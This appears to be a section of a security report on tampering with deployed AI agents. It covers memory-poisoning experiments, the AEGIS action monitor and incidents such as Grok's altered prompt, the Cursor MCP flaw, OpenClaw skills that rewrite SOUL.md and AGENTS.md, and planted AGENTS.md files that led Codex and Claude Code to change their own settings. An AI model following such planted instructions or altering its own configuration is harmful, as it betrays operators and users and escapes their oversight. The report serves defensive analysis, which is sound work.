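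3. In the Forget stage, which starts from a separate copy of the same notes, a user asks the agent to clean them up. The repair succeeds only if the false entry is gone or harmless and every required genuine note survives.

The attacker controls some of what the agent reads but cannot alter its configuration. The researchers ran every case on all 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5).

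| Outcome | Average | Range across combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The false entry stayed in the notes | 84.2% of all cases | 59% to 98% |
| The whole attack succeeded | 50.3% of all cases | 34% to 65% |
| The repair succeeded | 56.1% of poisoned cases | 21% to 93% |

Most attacks that failed after the Write stage failed because the agent recalled the entry but did not follow it. Repairs usually failed because agents did not keep all the required genuine notes. They kept them all in only 62.5% of poisoned cases, but removed or neutralised the false entry in 86.3%.

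No memory system was safest throughout, so an operator can't judge the risk from the memory system alone. With one called A-MEM, the OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.5 repaired 93% of its poisoned cases, while the Hermes agent running the same model repaired 24%.

The 50.3% covers only cases in which the agent receives the malicious content and later gets a task that gives it a reason to recall the entry. A real attacker would have to arrange both, so the figure is not the chance that a real agent will fall victim to such an attack. The researchers ran each case only once per combination. A model judged most outcomes and agreed with two human reviewers on about 91% of a sample. Even so, the results show that current agents often act on false notes while running exactly the configuration their operators approved.

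### Why the hash still matches

In all of these experiments, a program could hash the agent's configuration at every step and correctly find no change. What an agent does also depends on things the configuration refers to by name, such as a model or a remote tool, and on material the agent receives as it works.

| What changes | What the default checksum contains | Why the operator can't simply hash it |
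|---|---|---|
| A remote tool's code | The tool's name, description and parameters | The code is on the provider's server |
| A hosted model | The model's name, if the operator includes the settings | The provider keeps the weights |
| A file the agent has read | Nothing | Other people may change the file legitimately |
| The agent's stored notes | Nothing | The agent is supposed to add to them |

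Files, notes and the text that carries a prompt injection have no approved hash to compare theirs with. That is why attestation made no difference to prompt injection in the tests of Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI).

An operator could freeze the notes and let the agent read only approved files. This would make the hash more informative, but a patcher that could not read new manifests would be useless.

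### Checking actions instead of configuration

Another option is to ignore the cause and check whether the agent's actions fit its job. Li and colleagues built such a system, AEGIS, for research computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage. They are concerned with agents that have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions.

Each agent gets a profile that lists the files its job allows it to read or write, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number so an attacker can't swap in a more permissive one.

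On each machine, a program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, makes connections or starts other programs. Every second, a collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared storage, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

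The researchers tested four attacks:

- instructions hidden in a shared data file
- instructions left in a temporary folder by another user's job on the same machine
- a compromised tool
- two hijacked agents working together to smuggle data out

AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. That figure mostly reflects the reporting schedule, because the attacks began halfway through a one-second interval. With reports every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. Between 50 and 519 bytes had left the machine before detection, which is more than enough to contain a password, though small compared with a dataset.

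In a simulated version of the tests, the researchers removed one part of AEGIS at a time. It missed one of the four attacks whenever they removed the data limits, the list of sensitive files, the comparison across agents or the search for known injection phrases. A version that checked only file paths missed all four. Without the phrase search, AEGIS did not detect the compromised tool, and an attacker could reword those phrases. AEGIS therefore did not rely entirely on its rules about permitted actions, and the phrase search is off by default.

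AEGIS raised no alerts during six harmless workflows with 42 actions. If the actions were independent, this result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time at the default setting, but recording made programs that constantly open files take 24% longer in a stress test.

Li and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised the kernel, the collector or the job scheduler. The cluster's operator controls all three, so AEGIS protects the operator from a hijacked agent but gives an outside party no independent evidence. Its protection is also limited by the quality of the profile, and the first harmful action happens before AEGIS can respond.

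Both limits matter for the patcher. Its job is to contact GitHub and merge code, so a profile would have to allow that. AEGIS would detect an encrypted connection to a permitted address whether the patcher was merging a repair or a backdoor. It could detect the patcher reading another project's files or sending data to an unknown server. Judging the merge itself would require a check of the code, such as an automated test or a human review in the repository.

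The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities and practices by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a principle called "runtime assurance". It says that an agent's actions and accumulated state, including stored notes, should continue to satisfy the properties validated before deployment. The Consensus recommends that developers check new information before an agent stores it long term and save copies of the agent's memory that operators can restore. It also recommends monitoring that runs independently of the agent. Agentic JWT's checksum is weak because it relies on the agent's own reports.

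The principle is guidance and includes no measurements of how well these practices work. Restoring an earlier copy of the notes would reliably remove a false entry if the operator knew when it was added, but it would also erase everything the agent had correctly learned since that copy was made, including any warnings about malicious packages.

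## Incidents in which deployed agents' prompts or settings were changed

Most public reports of changes to AI systems in everyday use come from the company concerned or from firms that sell security products, and several describe a flaw that researchers demonstrated rather than an attack. The clearest case of an unauthorised change to a live prompt happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok answers users' posts on the social network X and, like the patcher, takes its standing instructions from a system prompt.

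### Grok, May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt so that the chatbot would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games or the name of a streaming service. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had circumvented the company's code review for prompts. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) said that an employee had made the change. xAI did not name the employee or explain how the change got past review.

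Users noticed the problem because Grok's replies had nothing to do with their questions. CNBC got the same replies from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours. The Associated Press dates the fix to the same Wednesday, so the altered prompt was probably live for less than a day. xAI published its explanation late on Thursday and gave no end time.

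It promised three controls:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

This was the second such change in about three months. In February, an employee had altered Grok's instructions without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder.

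A gateway that hashed the system prompt in every request would have detected a mismatch on the first request with the altered prompt, as long as the employee could not also register the new prompt. A TEE would have helped only if the measured program contained the approved prompt or its hash.

### Grok's published prompts, July 2025

Within two months, the published prompts turned out to be incomplete. On 7 July 2025, an update to code that fed into Grok's reply bot restored old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

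Willison, an independent AI researcher, read the published prompts on 10 July and guessed that a line about "politically incorrect" claims was the cause. xAI then blamed other lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line was missing from the published history because xAI updated the public copy by hand. The published prompt therefore differed from the one Grok was using. Willison recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

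### An approval that outlasted the approved contents

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, reads a list of MCP tool servers from a file in the project folder. Each entry contains a command that Cursor runs on the user's machine once the user has approved the entry. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) showed that this approval was tied to the entry's name, not its contents. Someone with write access to a shared repository could wait for a colleague to approve a harmless entry and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking again.

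Researchers at the security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Severity scores range from 7.2 out of 10 in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) to 8.8 in Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136*. According to Tenable, attackers had not exploited the flaw before its disclosure.

Comparing a hash of the entry's contents before each run would have exposed the swap. Version 1.3 has much the same effect, since any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval request. This is stricter than Goswami's checksum but causes more interruptions. The fix probably would not catch an attacker who edits a repository script that an approved entry runs, because the entry itself would not change.

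Attestation from a TEE would not have revealed the swap, because it was the genuine, unmodified editor that ran the changed command.

Hostile text could also lead GitHub's Copilot to change its own settings. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes the flaw, and Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists it as CVE-2025-53773.

### Instruction and settings files in 2026

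OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Jin and colleagues used in their experiments, loads its standing instructions from text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and AGENTS.md sets rules for its interactions and safety. Users extend the agent with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that other people publish.

In February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* described a skill called devinism, presented as an AI religion and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, so OpenClaw sends them to the model in every later session. Deleting the skill may leave those lines in place. VirusTotal does not say how many people installed it. Comparing hashes of both files with earlier ones would show that they had changed.

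Another skill in the same analysis, wake-up, adds a file called HEARTBEAT.md and instructs the agent to process it every four hours. The agent then contacts a server for new instructions. A hash would reveal the new file, but if the operator accepted it, the server's owner could keep changing the instructions without altering the hash.

Other OpenClaw cases are demonstrations. The review by MITRE (2026) includes a proof of concept in which researchers used a poisoned skill. The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem is so bad* reports that researchers from Zenity Labs took over an agent through a document and scheduled a task that overwrote SOUL.md every two minutes. An operator who restored the file after a hash mismatch would lose the repair within two minutes unless they also found and removed the task.

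Attackers have also targeted coding agents. In February, malware in at least 19 packages on npm, the public library of JavaScript code, added a hidden tool server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor and other assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* reports that the server carried instructions to collect passwords and login keys.

In October, the firm Forever Security found a malicious AGENTS.md file aimed at Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a customer's computer. Nobody knew how it had got there. The firm's software stopped the agent from installing the malicious package named in the file. In the firm's own tests, Codex ran the code in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Codex first changed its own settings, which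 apply to the whole computer, so every later session would also run the attacker's command.

The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. In about half of their tests, the agent changed the address where it sends requests, so an attacker's server could answer in place of the model. A checksum that covered only the prompt, the tools and the model's name would still match, so the operator would have to hash the server's address too.

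Anyone who can write to a database can change the prompts stored in it. In early 2026, the security company CodeWall used its own AI agent to attack Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours the agent had full read and write access to the production database, which included Lilli's system prompts. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, an intruder could have rewritten the prompts without releasing any new software, but CodeWall does not report that anyone did. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability, said that it had fixed it within hours, and found no evidence of access to client data. Its statement does not mention the prompts. CodeWall's claim that changing the prompts this way "leaves no log trail" is too broad, since an administrator can set a database to record every write.

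### When the approved release contains the change

Hash comparisons reveal unapproved edits, but a change that goes through the operator's normal release process gets approved as part of that process. Suppose an attacker adds an altered prompt to the patcher's source code. The release system builds the new version, computes its checksum and registers it. If the patcher runs in a TEE, the system also publishes the new measurement as the reference value. Every later check then compares the altered version with itself and succeeds. The TEE's signed evidence correctly shows GitHub that the patcher is running the approved version, but that version contains the attacker's prompt.

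Amazon narrowly avoided such a case in July 2025. An attacker obtained an access token with too many permissions and added malicious code to the repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. The release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, according to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A syntax error kept the code from running. AWS withdrew the version and published its SHA-256 hash. A customer who checked that hash before the malicious code was discovered would have confirmed only that their copy was the one AWS had released.

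In May 2026, attackers compromised the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. They planted code in storage that the release process later reused. Eight hours afterwards, a maintainer merged an ordinary change, which started the release process and ran the planted code. npm packages can carry a provenance attestation, a signed record of the repository and build process that produced them. Remote attestation instead covers what a machine is running. According to SLSA (2026), the project behind a framework for provenance records, the attack produced 84 malicious packages whose attestations named the correct repository and workflow.

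The malware then added itself to Claude Code's session hooks, which are commands that the agent's program runs automatically. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) notes that these hooks remain after the infected package is removed. A package with a valid attestation had therefore led to an unapproved change in the settings of an agent on the same machine. A separate hash of the agent's settings could have revealed the hooks.

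In July, a similar attack hit packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. The malware could rewrite the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini so that opening a project would run the malware again. The packages again had valid provenance, so checking it did not reveal the malware, according to @IT's *npmサプライチェーン攻撃は新段階に ClaudeやCursorを狙う自己増殖マルウェアの正体* (2026).

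An approved change can do harm without an attacker. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of its replies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company had tested the change for several weeks without seeing a problem. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance, and it removed the line on 20 April. During those four days, a hash comparison would have confirmed that the agent was running the approved prompt.

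### Which checks would have revealed each change

No report says that the affected system used an agent checksum or a TEE, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from how the checks work. A checksum that nobody compared again after registration would not have revealed any of these changes.

| Case | Who made the change, and how | Recheck at each call | Attestation from a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
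| Grok, May 2025 | An employee, by getting round code review | Yes, unless the employee could also register the new prompt | Only if the measurement covered the approved prompt or its hash |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI, through a code update | Only if it covered the finished prompt and xAI had not registered the new version | No, if xAI had approved the update |
| Cursor flaw | Researchers, by editing an approved entry | Yes, if it covered the entry's contents | No |
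| OpenClaw's devinism skill | The skill's author, through an installer | Yes, if it covered SOUL.md and AGENTS.md | Only if the TEE measured the files again or the program checked them |
| TanStack packages | Attackers, through the release process | Not the bad packages, but it could reveal the new hooks | No, if the bad release supplied the reference value |
| Claude Code prompt, April 2026 | Anthropic, through a normal release | No | No |

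### Controls on changes

Two-person review means that nobody can approve their own change. An employee bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025, so the deployment system has to enforce the rule. It could refuse any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, and operators could stop individual accounts from writing directly to the live prompt. The same rule should cover the registration of new prompts.

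Reviewers are better at stopping unauthorised changes than at predicting the effects of approved ones. In March 2026, Anthropic released a bug that made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. The code had passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it gradually releases any change that might make the agent less capable.

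Signed releases let users verify who published a version. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available to Cursor users for about 11 hours through Open VSX, a marketplace for editor extensions. It planted a back door on developers' machines and affected at most 5,000 users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Cursor said that Anthropic had not developed that version. If Cursor had required a signature from Anthropic's own key, it could have rejected the copy. This requirement would not have stopped the TanStack packages, which came from the genuine release process.

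A waiting period can help with both. GMO Flatt Security, which analysed the AsyncAPI attack, recommends that developers delay installing new package versions. The tampered extension was available for 11 hours, so a one-day delay would have outlasted it. But a delay would also postpone urgent repairs, which an agent like the patcher is meant to install quickly.

Public logs of prompts let outsiders see what changed and when. For a log to be reliable, the deployment system has to write each entry itself, and the entry has to contain the finished prompt, including any text that other code adds. Grok's log did not meet the first requirement and may not have met the second. Even with a reliable log, outsiders need evidence that the live system uses the logged text. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could provide that evidence if the program inside it rejected any prompt that was not in the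 log. Companies that treat their prompts as trade secrets could publish hashes instead of the text.

Drift alerts notify operators when a live configuration no longer matches the approved one. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* recommends keeping prompts and safety settings in a versioned store, requiring a written reason and sign-off for each production change, and recording who made it. It also recommends comparing development, test and production systems on a schedule, which can reveal small differences that have built up over months.

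Such an alert could have caught Grok's altered prompt in May 2025 or the lines that devinism added to an agent's files. It would not go off if a bad release had already replaced the approved version.

### What the reports leave unknown

These cases do not show how often people change deployed agents without authorisation, because nobody has published the number of agents in use alongside the number altered. Most of the reported figures measure exposure. For example, the 5,000 Cursor users are an upper limit on how many people received the tampered extension, not a count of agents that behaved differently.

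These incidents also do not show how many changes go unnoticed. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, suspected that whoever altered Grok's prompt had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. A more careful edit might have affected only questions about South Africa and escaped attention for much longer. Even Anthropic, which knew what it had changed, at first found it hard to distinguish complaints about Claude Code from normal variation in user feedback.

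None of these incidents involved writing to a deployed agent's process memory or attaching a debugger to it, though a public case may exist elsewhere. The closest examples are the Amazon and TanStack attacks, in which intruders read a build system's memory to steal access tokens, as AWS (2025) and SLSA describe. With those tokens, they could publish altered software under a trusted name, which reaches many more machines than changing one running process.
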